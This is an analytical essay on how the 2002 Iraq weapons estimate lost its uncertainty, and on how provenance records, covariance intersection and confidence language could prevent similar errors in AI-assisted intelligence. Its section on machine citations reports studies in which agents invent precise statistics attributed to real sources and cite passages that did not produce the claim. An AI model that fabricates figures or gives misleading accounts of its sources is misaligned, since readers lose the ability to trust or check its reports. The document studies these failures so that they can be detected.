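The main evidence for the nuclear judgment was Iraq's buying of high-strength aluminium tubes. The agencies learned of it in 2001, and a seized shipment gave them samples they could measure. The CIA thought the tubes were rotors for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, where most of the government's nuclear experts worked, thought they were for artillery rockets.

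The Department of Energy had the better case. The tubes matched the dimensions and alloy of a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Centrifuges made from them would have worked so poorly that Iraq would have needed at least 10,000 to produce material for one bomb a year. The CIA drew support from the army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose experts on conventional weapons said the tubes were a bad choice for rockets. But the centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the Iraqi rocket's dimensions, although Energy had published them in August 2001.

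The CIA also turned down a chance to test its view. One of its officers suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused in early September 2002, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

The estimate included this disagreement. In the declassified text, the CIA's *Key Judgments* (2002), the State Department's intelligence bureau explains in two paragraphs why it was not persuaded, and the Energy Department's view appears in brackets after the majority's. Annexes gave more detail. The dissent was well recorded by the usual standards, but it still gave readers a poor idea of the state of the argument.

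One reason was the phrase "most agencies", which gave each agency equal weight on a question about centrifuge engineering. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the agency that analyses satellite images both sided with the CIA. Each counted as much as the Department of Energy, which disagreed and had far more expertise.

The phrase also hid a contradiction. The CIA, the DIA and Energy all judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The CIA and the DIA would not have reached that judgment without the tubes, while Energy relied on other purchases, activity at suspect sites and reports about African uranium. A reader who accepted Energy's view of the tubes and the CIA's view of everything else would have had no grounds to conclude that Iraq was rebuilding. The WMD Commission thought Energy's position was flawed too. One of the department's analysts told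 the commission that Energy "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding.

### Uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about Niger selling uranium to Iraq. One included the purported exact text of an agreement for 500 tons. Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more information, and the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no such contract. He also recalled a 1999 meeting with Iraqis who he thought wanted to discuss uranium.

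The estimate's key judgments did not include the claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. The estimate says on page 24 that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying" to obtain uranium, but that the intelligence agencies could not confirm whether it had succeeded. The State Department's intelligence bureau considered the African claims "highly dubious", but its comment appears about sixty pages later in an annex on the aluminium tubes, where a reader checking the uranium passage would have had no reason to look.

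The CIA did pass doubts to the White House that month, when Bush was preparing a speech to give in Cincinnati. The agency said it had told Congress that the Africa story was "overblown" and that it disagreed with the British about it, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Bush gave the speech on 7 October without the claim.

Two days later, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome papers that appeared to document the sale. State Department analysts questioned them almost immediately, but the CIA's weapons analysts did not obtain copies for several months. When the International Atomic Energy Agency saw the papers in 2003, it concluded at once that they were forgeries. One gave the date of a meeting as "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday.

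In January 2003, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked why, apart from the tubes, analysts thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. This was an excellent question because it tested whether the judgment had any independent support. The CIA's analysts cited Iraq's reported attempts to get uranium from Africa and did not mention the doubts about the documents. On 28 January Bush told Congress that the British government had learned that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. No one from the intelligence agencies had asked him to remove the line. The CIA withdrew the three original reports in April, after the invasion had begun.

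### How layering hid the uncertainty

Both inquiries criticised what they called layering, in which analysts base a new judgment on an earlier one without carrying forward its uncertainty. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 60 per cent chance that Iraq has mobile biological laboratories. If it has them, there is an 85 per cent chance that it also has chemical weapons; if not, the chance is 25 per cent. The overall chance of chemical weapons is then 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 61 per cent. An analyst who treats the laboratories as a fact gets 85 per cent. On the scale that American analysts now use, that raises the judgment from "likely" to "very likely" without any new evidence.

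A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme. Curveball's reports about biological weapons made them more confident that it had chemical weapons too. He had given no information about chemical weapons, but the analysts reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones as well.

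Analysts estimated Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile at 100 to 500 tons, mainly because of gaps in Iraq's accounts and its capacity to make more. They wrote that Iraq had added much of it in the past year, relying on satellite images of trucks at ammunition depots that they thought were moving chemical weapons. The trucks were probably doing routine work. The United States had also more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites, and analysts did not know how much coverage had grown. Some of the apparent increase in activity may therefore have come from taking more images.

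The president's daily intelligence briefing made the problem worse. Its articles were short, their headlines were sometimes more alarming than the text, and several articles based on one source could look like separate confirmations. When one official asked for more on Iraq, the answer often went to all the readers as another article, and they could take the number of articles as a sign of how serious the subject was.

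### What each version left out

The full estimate, about 90 pages long, included the dissents but did not disclose that the judgment on biological weapons depended almost entirely on one man whom no American had questioned. It stated twice that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme before admitting, on page 13, that US intelligence agencies knew even less about the programme than they had before the 1991 Gulf War.

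Bush received a one-page version of the estimate, called the President's Summary, which said that most agencies linked the tubes to uranium enrichment but that State and Energy thought conventional weapons the more likely use. *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) cites officials who said that Tenet handed Bush the page and that Bush read it in Tenet's presence. The dissent therefore reached the president, although Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, later said that nobody had told him of doubts about the underlying intelligence. The sentences made public from the summary name the dissenting departments but do not give their technical reasons. They also soften State's position on the wider programme, saying that the evidence indicated "at most" a limited effort to rebuild.

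The CIA released a public white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), a week before Congress voted on the use of force. It opens by stating that Iraq "has continued" its weapons programmes, whereas the classified text reads "We judge that Iraq has continued". The white paper reported that most intelligence specialists thought Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges and that "some" disagreed, but did not reveal that the dissenters included the government's nuclear experts. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reported the Senate committee's finding that the white paper also overstated what the agencies knew about Iraq's stockpiles and, in one case, added threatening language.

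The qualifications were missing partly for bureaucratic reasons. The White House had asked for a white paper in May 2002, before anyone had requested a classified estimate, so officials drafted the two separately. Phrases such as "we assess" disappeared when they later tried to make the texts match. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) judged the differences more harshly, as misrepresentation by the intelligence agencies themselves.

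Members of Congress could read the classified estimate in secure rooms on Capitol Hill. The Washington Post, citing aides who looked after the copies, reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the five-page summary. The estimate's length may have reassured the others. The WMD Commission noted that the bulk of such a document suggests plenty of evidence behind its key judgments.

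### The British dossier

The British government published its own dossier on 24 September 2002. Lord Butler's 2004 review found that the Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares Britain's top-level assessments, had warned about the limits of its intelligence, but that the dossier did not make those warnings clear enough. The best-known example was the claim that Iraq could use some of its chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Butler said the dossier should not have included the claim without explaining what it referred to, which was probably battlefield munitions and not long-range missiles.

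Butler considered the dossier's claim that Iraq had sought African uranium well founded, because Britain had other intelligence about an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999 and had not used the forged papers. But in June 2003 CIA analysts told Tenet that, without those papers, they no longer had enough reporting to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad. Bush's sentence about what the British had learned accurately reported their position, but listeners could not tell from it that the CIA had disputed the claim.

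Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which reported in 2016, was more critical. It found that Prime Minister Tony Blair and the dossier had presented the judgments with unjustified certainty. Chilcot also said that nobody had challenged the flawed assessments and that somebody should have.

### Whether the leaders had already decided

Perhaps none of this mattered, because Bush and Blair had already made up their minds. The timing partly supports this. In July 2002 Blair wrote to Bush that he would be with him "whatever". Cheney told a veterans' convention on 26 August that there was "no doubt" Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, more than a month before the estimate existed. *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* (Barstow, Broad and Gerth, 2004) recounts that he also called the tubes "irrefutable evidence" in September. Senators, not the White House, asked for the estimate, and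 the agencies wrote it in about three weeks. *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* (Prados) argues from declassified drafts that the public campaign came before the analysis.

Within a week of receiving the one-page summary, Bush gave a speech in Cincinnati that cited the tubes as part of the evidence for a nuclear programme and did not mention that the agencies disagreed about them. In January 2003 he received another summary, in which the agencies said they thought Iraq was unlikely to attack the United States unless its government faced destruction. He and his colleagues went on warning of such an attack. Clearer sourcing would therefore probably have changed these leaders' speeches more than their decision to invade.

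The inquiries do not settle whether political pressure influenced the estimate. The Senate committee and the WMD Commission both looked for cases in which such pressure had changed an analyst's judgment, and the commission reported finding none. But Bush had not authorised the commission to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, and the senators left officials' public statements for a later report. The White House also refused to show the senators the president's daily briefings. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) judged that the sudden change in the 2002 estimate suggested undue influence but did not prove it. Influence can also be milder than an order to change a conclusion. Analysts told the commission that managers rewarded work that fitted the consensus, and one official described a general climate in which war seemed inevitable.

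The argument is weaker for people who had not decided. Congress voted after the white paper came out, and many members were relying on that text, which omitted the qualifications. The Senate approved the use of force by 77 votes to 23, so better information would have had to change more than two dozen votes to stop it. That seems unlikely, though better information might have led to more conditions or a delay. Powell is a better example, because doubts did change what he said when they reached him. He knew about the dispute over the tubes, partly because his own department was on one side of it, and he mentioned it at the United Nations. He did not know about Curveball's problems, and he presented the mobile laboratories as fact.

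Even if analysts had been completely honest about their sources, they would not have reached the right answer. Iraq had used chemical weapons and had misled inspectors for years, so it was reasonable to suspect that it still had some. The WMD Commission did not blame analysts for that suspicion. An honest estimate would have stated that Iraq's history made it plausible that it still had the weapons, but that there was little recent evidence of them. A leader could still have chosen war on that basis, but would have had to defend it as a precaution.

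### What a machine could repeat

Several of these failures were clerical, most clearly the handling of the fabricator's report, and software could repeat them much faster. Suppose the DIA had learned that the man with a relative in the missile brigade's barracks was lying, and had issued a notice without withdrawing his report. A language model searching for information about the brigade would find and quote the report and, unlike an analyst, would have no chance of remembering the notice. If someone had linked the notice to the report, the same system could within seconds flag every assessment that used the report. The commission complained in 2005 that the agencies had no electronic way to track which sources a finished paper relied on.

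Layering is at least as easy to automate. A summary generated on Monday can enter the database that another model searches on Tuesday, and any qualification left out of the summary is then permanently lost. Models that shorten text can also turn "we judge that Iraq has" into "Iraq has", a change that people made by hand in the white paper.

AI might have done better than the human analysts at assessing the aluminum tubes. An Energy Department report had listed the Iraqi rocket's dimensions more than a year before the estimate, and comparing them with the tubes' measurements is an ordinary search task. But the US Army's rocket analysts said they had never received that report, so a search tool would have helped them only if it had access to the report.

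Other failures were choices. The German service did not want the embarrassment of disowning its source, the CIA did not want the specifications of the Italian rocket, and the Department of Energy did not want to be the department that denied a nuclear threat on the eve of a war. After the invasion, an analyst who argued that Curveball had lied was "read the riot act" by his office director and later told to leave his unit. A better record of the sources would have made such choices easier to detect, but someone with authority would still have had to be willing to look for them.

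## Tracing a fused judgment back to its sources

The electronic source tracking that the WMD Commission found missing in 2005 is now possible. Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and who or what has handled it. Lineage is the part that lists each processing step from source data to output.

### Recording lineage with PROV

One established format for lineage is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes lineage using entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as an image, a file or an idea. An activity is an event that uses entities or produces new ones, such as running a detector on an image. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for what happened. For each activity, the record shows what it used, what it produced and which agent was responsible.

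A simplified record for the launcher warning might look like this:

| Activity | Used | Generated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pass | – | Image | Imagery agency |
| Detector run | Image | Label: "launcher, 0.91" | Detector, version 4 |
| Translation | Recording of radio call | English transcript | Translation software |
| Meeting with source | Relative's story | Report on cancelled leave | Handler |
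| Merging of records | Label, radar contact, database entry for the brigade | Track leaving the garrison | Merging software |
| Summary | Track, transcript, report on leave | Draft paragraph | Language model |
| Assessment | Draft paragraph | Warning | All-source analyst |

The analyst in the last row used only the draft paragraph. To find out what the warning is based on, someone has to follow the links back through the draft and the track to the image. PROV lets software follow these links automatically. It can also record the plan an agent followed, which for a language model could include the instructions it received.

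PROV also has a relation for entities that are no longer valid. In 2002, no link connected the notice about a fabricator to his report. This relation would supply that link, and software could then follow the record from the report to every paragraph based on it.

The standard also distinguishes between using something and deriving something else from it. In W3C's example, a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, so the painter used the paint but the painting does not derive from it. PROV has no rule for deciding when a derivation exists and leaves that to whoever keeps the record. The decision is easy for a sum, where every number affects the total, but much harder for the language model in the table. Software can log that the model received the track, the transcript and the report on leave, but the log does not show which of them led to a particular sentence.

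A record can also follow the PROV standard and still be nearly useless, because PROV allows an entry to give the time a paragraph was created and omit the process that produced it.

### Where the trail breaks

Merging is the earliest weak point, because the finished track doesn't show how strong each match was. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when a robot tries to identify a landmark. The software calculates what each known landmark should look like from the robot's estimated position, compares that with the actual measurement, and picks the closest match after allowing for uncertainty. If even the closest match is too far off, the software leaves the measurement unmatched. Otherwise, later calculations treat the match as known.

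An agency can avoid this by keeping the original records, storing the strength of each match, and making every merge reversible. That takes more storage and slows searches. Analysts also lose some of the convenience of merging, because the merged track still has three messy records underneath it.

Translation also loses information. Suppose the caller used a word that can mean either the whole brigade or its supply depot, and the software chose "brigade". The English transcript would not show that the word was ambiguous. Two translations of the same call can also look like separate calls, because their wording differs and a search for duplicate text would miss them. The remedy is to keep the audio, a transcript in the original language and any plausible alternative readings. Storing this material is cheap, but linguists are scarce, and an agency may be allowed to share the English text much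 more widely than the recording.

Agencies also buy data. A company might sell a feed of vehicle movements near the garrison, assembled from phone locations, commercial satellites and other companies' feeds. If one of those satellites took the image that the agency already has, the feed will seem to confirm the image. Under ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*, agencies must make reasonable efforts to find out who originally produced such data and how the seller generated and combined it. Those efforts may fail, particularly if the seller regards its suppliers as a trade secret. The agency could make disclosure a condition of the contract, but the seller might then charge more or refuse to sell. At a minimum, the agency can keep an unaltered copy of the data, record when it arrived, and label its origin as unknown.

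Many systems convert each passage into a long list of numbers so that they can search by meaning rather than exact words. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Nobody can identify the source from the numbers alone, so the system has to store an identifier with each list that leads back to the passage, the version of the document and the software that did the conversion. This takes little work at first. Most of the work comes later, because changing the software means converting the whole archive again, and withdrawing a report means finding and deleting every list made from it.

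Source identifiers no longer help once a model has learned from the reports in training, or has combined an image, a signal and a text into a single score, since no part of that score comes from the image alone. If engineers keep the inputs, they can rerun the model without one of them to see how much the score changes. This takes computing time and works only if they have also kept the exact version of the model.

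Finally, a language model may turn twenty reports into one sentence. An agency can store the exact passages the model received, along with its instructions, version and output. This record can be highly sensitive, since it gathers in one place information that was kept apart in twenty reports. The agency can also require a citation for every sentence, but the experiments below show that the citations are often wrong.

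### One source counted three times

Suppose a leader initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the brigade is preparing for combat. Three reports then arrive saying that its commander has cancelled leave. Each has a likelihood ratio of four, meaning it would be four times as likely to appear if the brigade were preparing for combat as if it were not.

The arithmetic is easiest with odds. A 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9. One report multiplies the odds by four, giving 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. If the second report is independent of the first, it multiplies them by four again, to 16 to 9, or 64 per cent. A third independent report brings them to 64 to 9, or about 88 per cent.

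Suppose that all three reports come from the relative in the barracks. The handler wrote the first, a friendly foreign service picked up the story and passed it back as the second, and a language model's summary of both went into the database as the third. Once the first report existed, the other two would have followed whether or not the story was true, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and they don't change the odds. The probability is still about 31 per cent, which is "unlikely" on the ICD 203 scale. Treating the reports as independent would have made it "very likely".

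Intelligence officers call it circular reporting when a service's own information comes back to it looking like confirmation. The problem is much older than AI. The CIA's three reports on uranium from Niger, for example, all came from one foreign service. Language models make circular reporting harder to spot because they paraphrase. A clerk who copied a report left the same phrases in both versions, but a model can write five versions with hardly a phrase in common.

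W3C gives almost this situation as an example, in which decision-makers receive the same piece of knowledge from several sources and need to examine its provenance. With complete lineage, software could trace all three reports back to the relative and count them as one source.

Many reports are only partly independent. If the foreign service had read the handler's report and then sent someone to look at the barracks, its own report would add some new evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 2 for that evidence, the odds become 8 to 9, a probability of 47 per cent. An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss three independent reports as copies. She would then tell the leader 31 per cent when the probability should be 88 per cent, and the leader may fail to prepare for a real attack.

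### Combining estimates when nobody knows the overlap

Engineers who combine sensor data often face this problem without a record of the data's lineage. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) describes drones that exchange estimates of where objects are at sea. The drones' errors can be related because the drones started from the same assumptions, saw the same things, used the same model of how objects move, or passed on one another's information. Intelligence agencies could have all four problems. For example, two detectors trained on the same summer photographs may both fail in similar cloudy conditions, even if they process different images.

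People often assume independence anyway. Gammelli and colleagues multiply the likelihoods of a robot's separate sensor readings, much as in the example above. They acknowledge that the readings are not independent, since neighbouring beams can hit the same object, but say the assumption works well in many practical settings. It works less well when estimates pass repeatedly between systems.

For that situation, engineers have a method called covariance intersection. Suppose two sensors estimate the launcher's distance from the garrison as x₁ and x₂. The variances V₁ and V₂ describe how uncertain the estimates are, and a larger variance means more uncertainty. The method chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and calculates a combined variance V and a combined estimate x:

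1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂

x = V × [w × x₁/V₁ + (1 − w) × x₂/V₂]

The ordinary formula for independent estimates adds 1/V₁ and 1/V₂ in full. The weights in covariance intersection add up to one, so the method never counts more than one sensor's worth of information about the distance.

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) gives the simplest numerical case, in which both variances are 1. If a satellite puts the launcher at 20 kilometres and a radar puts it at 22, the ordinary formula and covariance intersection with equal weights both put it at 21. The ordinary formula gives a variance of 0.5, so the combined estimate looks twice as precise as either sensor's. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1, the same as each sensor's. If the two sensors shared exactly the same error, 1 would be correct and 0.5 would overstate the precision.

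The method can still help when the sensors are accurate in different directions. Suppose the satellite locates the launcher to within about 1 kilometre from east to west and 2 from north to south, while the radar locates it to within about 2 from east to west and 1 from north to south. The formula is the same, except that tables of numbers called covariance matrices replace the single variances. If the sensors' errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is about 0.9 kilometres in each direction. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives about 1.3 kilometres, which is worse than each sensor's better direction but much better than its poorer one.

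*State Estimation* (2026) explains that, whatever weight is chosen, the method is guaranteed not to overstate the precision of the combined estimate, as long as the original estimates did not overstate theirs. The paper also notes that the method treats all the data as completely correlated, so it understates precision when some of the information is independent.

Lineage is useful to the engineer as well as the leader. In Graf's case, if someone established that the correlation between the two errors was 0.5, the correct variance would be 0.75, which is more precise than the cautious answer and safer than the optimistic one. Graf attributes the gap between the two methods to not knowing the correlation. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) examines a variant of covariance intersection that separates the part of each error known to be independent from the part that may be shared.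 A lineage record could help identify the two parts.

Covariance intersection works on measurements such as positions, but its principle also applies to a judgment such as "preparing for combat". If an analyst gives the three reports about cancelled leave weights that add up to one, their likelihood ratios of 4 combine to a single 4, and her estimate returns to 31 per cent. When she cannot establish whether the reports are independent, she could give the leader both figures and explain that the answer depends on whether one man is the source of all three.

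### How often machine citations support the text

Most readers of machine-written text will see where its claims came from only through its citations. Published figures for citation accuracy vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Some check whether each existing citation supports its sentence. Others check whether every sentence that needs a citation has a good one, so they also count missing citations as failures.

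Commercial systems did fairly well on the more lenient measure in 2025. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises results from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 demanding research tasks. Citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Anthropic's Claude with web search. On another set of 100 tasks, taken from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored only 65 per cent for citation quality.

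Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, used the stricter measure and traced where the errors began. They tested three leading open-source "deep research" systems, in which several AI agents search the web, take notes and write a long report with citations. For 20 questions, a language model checked whether each sentence in the final report needed a citation and, if so, whether the cited sources supported it. The share that passed was 58.7 per cent for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 per cent for MS-Agent and 7.1 per cent for TrajectoryKit.

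A sentence that fails the check may still be true. In AI-Q, about 31 per cent of the errors were statements that the agent's own material did not support, and the rest were citation problems. In TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, 95 per cent of the errors were unsupported statements. Its final agent often invented a precise statistic and attributed it to a real source that did not contain it. This would be especially dangerous for an intelligence reader, because a precise number with a reference looks like strong evidence.

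The team also checked each agent's output against the material it had received. Agents that summarised one document at a time mostly did well, with mistakes in 0.9 per cent of sampled sentences in MS-Agent and 14.9 per cent in TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, the agent that summarised all the search results together made mistakes in 62 per cent of sampled sentences, and the agent that turned such material into research notes made them in 70.8 per cent. AI-Q used a weaker model for the note-taking, which may explain some of the difference, and the researchers did not run a controlled comparison. Still, the pattern is worrying for machine fusion, which is meant to combine documents.

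Errors also passed from one agent to the next. In one case, a search agent invented a claim and the next two agents repeated it accurately. Someone who checked only whether the final agent had represented its notes correctly would have found nothing wrong.

The researchers tried two simple changes to AI-Q. They gave its final agent short extracts from the original pages instead of another agent's notes and, separately, told it not to use information without a citation. In a test on 50 questions, each change raised the share of properly supported sentences from about 65 to 70 per cent without lowering the quality of the reports. With the extracts, 94 per cent of the citations AI-Q gave were sound, up from 88. A reader who spot-checked the improved system's citations could therefore have thought it excellent, even though about three sentences in ten still lacked proper support.

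These figures are uncertain. The language model used for judging agreed with human reviewers on 76 per cent of 50 test sentences. MS-Agent used GPT-5 and its smaller versions, which newer models have overtaken. All of these systems worked on public web pages. Intelligence reports are shorter and more repetitive, and many are translations, so the error rates for a launcher warning could be higher or lower.

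### A citation that agrees and a citation that produced the claim

A citation can support a sentence that actually came from somewhere else. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped to cause the statement. If a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany because it learned this in training, and then looks for a document to cite, the citation is correct but not faithful, which they call post-rationalisation.

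They tested for it by adding a few words from a model's answer to another document and asking the question again. The model cited the altered document in 57 per cent of cases when the document was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12 per cent when it was random. They tested only one model, now an old one, and did not measure how often it would have cited the same documents without the added words.

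Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with that comparison. They gave a small open model five passages per question and required one citation at the end of every sentence. Then they copied four words from an answer into a passage the model had not cited and left the genuine source in place. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

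The citation moved in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9 per cent on a set based on other web pages. Without the four added words, it never moved. Adding the words to a passage that the model was already citing for another sentence reduced how often it cited that passage anywhere in the answer, from 100 per cent to between 79 and 90 per cent. Without the earlier figure, a reader could mistake that high rate for an effect of the added words.

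They also tested three versions of the model that other developers had trained to search for answers. None was measurably better at citing what it had used, and one was slightly worse on one set of questions. That makes sense, since the training rewarded correct answers regardless of which sources the model cited.

The experiment shows that a model can cite a passage because of its wording, even when the passage had no part in the original answer. It does not prove that the model ignored its sources. The altered passage contained the words of the answer, so a model told to rely on the passages could reasonably cite it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check the cases by hand.

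A correct citation may be enough for a reader who wants to know whether a statement is true. If the transcript contains a request for fuel trucks, how the model came to mention them hardly matters. What led the model to a statement does matter when somebody withdraws a source. Suppose the relative's story led the model to conclude that the brigade was dispersing, but the model cited the radio call because it fitted that conclusion. If the handler later discovers that the relative lied, a search for every sentence that cites his story will miss the most important one. Knowing what led to a judgment also matters when counting the sources behind it, because a judgment that cites three reports may have come from one.

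Agencies can test whether a report contributed to a sentence by removing the report and asking the model to write the paragraph again. If the sentence disappears, the report probably helped to produce it. If the sentence remains, the result is ambiguous, because another report may be enough to support it or the model may be drawing on its training. When either of two reports is enough, the sentence will remain unless both are removed together, and testing every pair among twenty reports takes 190 runs. Asking the model which report it relied on is much quicker, but its explanation may not match how it produced the sentence.

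Analysts also reach conclusions first and find references afterwards. But a colleague can question the analyst, who may remember the meeting at which she made up her mind.

### Lineage in intelligence systems

Agencies have published little about how their classified systems record lineage. Their published rules mostly deal with the start and end of the process. ODNI's policy on commercial data covers what happens when the data arrives, and ICD 206 covers the citations in a finished product.

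The commercial policy is stricter for data that could reveal a lot about Americans, such as their health or daily movements. Before acquiring such data, agencies must try to find out, as far as operational security allows, whether another agency has already obtained the same or similar data from that source. This check would help catch double counting, although its stated purposes are efficiency, privacy and security. Vehicle movements around a foreign garrison would normally fall outside the stricter rules. Agencies must assess the quality of all commercial data and, where practicable, share their documentation with one another. In an emergency, an agency can acquire even sensitive data before completing the checks, as long as it completes them promptly afterwards.

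*After the Intelligence Cycle*, published in The Cipher Brief by practitioners who are building a commercial intelligence service around AI, describes a more ambitious design. It argues that a finished report loses much of the analyst's work, including the alternatives she considered and the biases she saw in her sources. In the practitioners' system, every item carries its source, the automated step that brought it to the analyst's attention, and each decision an analyst made about it. The system preserves judgments as the analysts made them, so nobody can quietly improve them later. People make the judgments and software records them, partly because the designers do not trust a model's account of its own reasoning.

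Such a record would give a leader far more to question than an endnote does. In the launcher case, she could see that a detector had flagged the image for the analyst, and that the analyst had accepted the label without opening the image. The designers concede that they have not yet shown long-term results. Their customers are also mostly companies, which do not face the secrecy rules that would stop many officials from opening the record. Analysts would also have to log their decisions as they work, which people under pressure tend to skip.

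### Signs that a product's provenance is incomplete

A reader can often notice gaps without any access to the underlying system:

- A citation leads to another summary. Hirsch and colleagues found that MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited an agent's working notes in place of a source document.
- The product has a date but the evidence does not, so nobody can tell whether "vehicles outside the base" describes this morning or last month.
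- Separate reports share an odd detail, such as the same misspelt name or the same unusually exact number of trucks.
- The text mentions several sources, but the briefer can name only one person or sensor that actually observed anything.
- A phrase such as "analysis indicates" appears with no analyst, program or version attached to it.
- A precise figure in the text does not appear in the report that the text cites.
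- Nobody can work out which sentences would have to change if the agency withdrew a particular report.

The warning may still be true despite these signs, because the first reports of a real attack would probably arrive in a hurry, with gaps in their records. A complete record can also lead back to a source who lied. But until someone has traced the reports about cancelled leave, the leader has no good reason to treat them as more than one report.

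## How to read a confidence figure

A leader who has traced the launcher warning back to its sources still has to decide how strongly to believe it. The briefer will probably talk about "confidence" in the warning, but people who work with intelligence use that word for three different quantities.

A model score is the number that software attaches to its own output. Likelihood is the probability of an event, such as a brigade preparing for combat. Analytic confidence is how sound analysts think the basis for their judgment is, and they state it as low, moderate or high.

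A detector's score, an analyst's judgment of likelihood and her confidence in that judgment can differ without anyone having made a mistake. In the launcher case, the detector's score for one grey shape is 0.91, the analyst judges that combat preparation is "likely", and her confidence is low. A briefer who tells the president "we are 91 per cent confident they are preparing for war" has attached the detector's number to the analyst's judgment and left out her warning that the evidence is weak.

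### The likelihood scale

In ICD 203, ODNI gives analysts two sets of words for likelihood and a range for each pair.

| Term | Alternative term | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
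| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts who mix the two sets of terms must add a note explaining that corresponding terms express the same probability. The scale runs from 1 to 99 per cent, so it has no term for certainty.

Some of the bands are wide. "Likely" covers both 56 per cent (odds of about 5 to 4) and 79 per cent (nearly 4 to 1). A leader deciding whether to put bombers on alert might treat the two very differently, and so has reason to ask the analysts where in the band their estimate falls.

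ICD 203 bans putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, so an analyst may not write "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely". A hurried reader of that sentence might remember only "high" and "attack".

Analysts may not use the scale much. In *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a former analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage of them used it. The former analyst thinks seven bands are too fine and proposes four. This is only one person's recollection, but it is a reason not to assume that "likely" in an email or phone call means 55 to 80 per cent.

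### What low, moderate and high mean

ICD 203 has no comparable table for analytic confidence. It lists what confidence may rest on, such as the quantity and quality of sources, the logic of the argument and the analysts' understanding of the topic, but it doesn't define the three levels.

A paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, describes the results. ODNI (2024) released the paper after a freedom of information request, but its information ends in April 2019. Most agencies accepted the three levels but disagreed about how to choose between them. All gave most weight to the quality of the sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default for most products.

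Senior readers complained that they found the statements confusing. In 2013 a senior official, Robert Cardillo, told analysts working on the president's daily briefing to state probability and confidence separately, and ODNI put that rule into ICD 203 two years later. The confusion continued, and agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018. The university's authors thought the agencies should seriously consider refining or replacing the levels. Practice may have improved since 2019, but ICD 203 was still on ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* list in April 2026. (The poorly defined levels in the 2002 Iraq estimate were an early case of the same problem.)

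A deeper difficulty, according to the paper, is that the same evidence affects both quantities. In its fictional examples, an analyst can reasonably write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and that she has moderate confidence in this. But she can't sensibly write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that she has low confidence, because a weak basis gives her no grounds for near-certainty.

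A leader can use analytic confidence by asking how far the likelihood could move when the next report arrives. If an analyst puts the likelihood of combat preparation at 60 per cent with low confidence, because a clear photograph could move her estimate to 20 or 95, waiting two hours for the next satellite pass would be very valuable. If she says 60 per cent with high confidence, perhaps because good sources agree that the hostile leader has not made up his mind, another photograph would change little.

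### How often a detection is right

Leaders need to ask a different kind of question about model scores. Suppose engineers have tested the launcher detector on images cut into small squares, called tiles. It finds 95 per cent of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the tiles without one. One tile in 1,000 contains a launcher.

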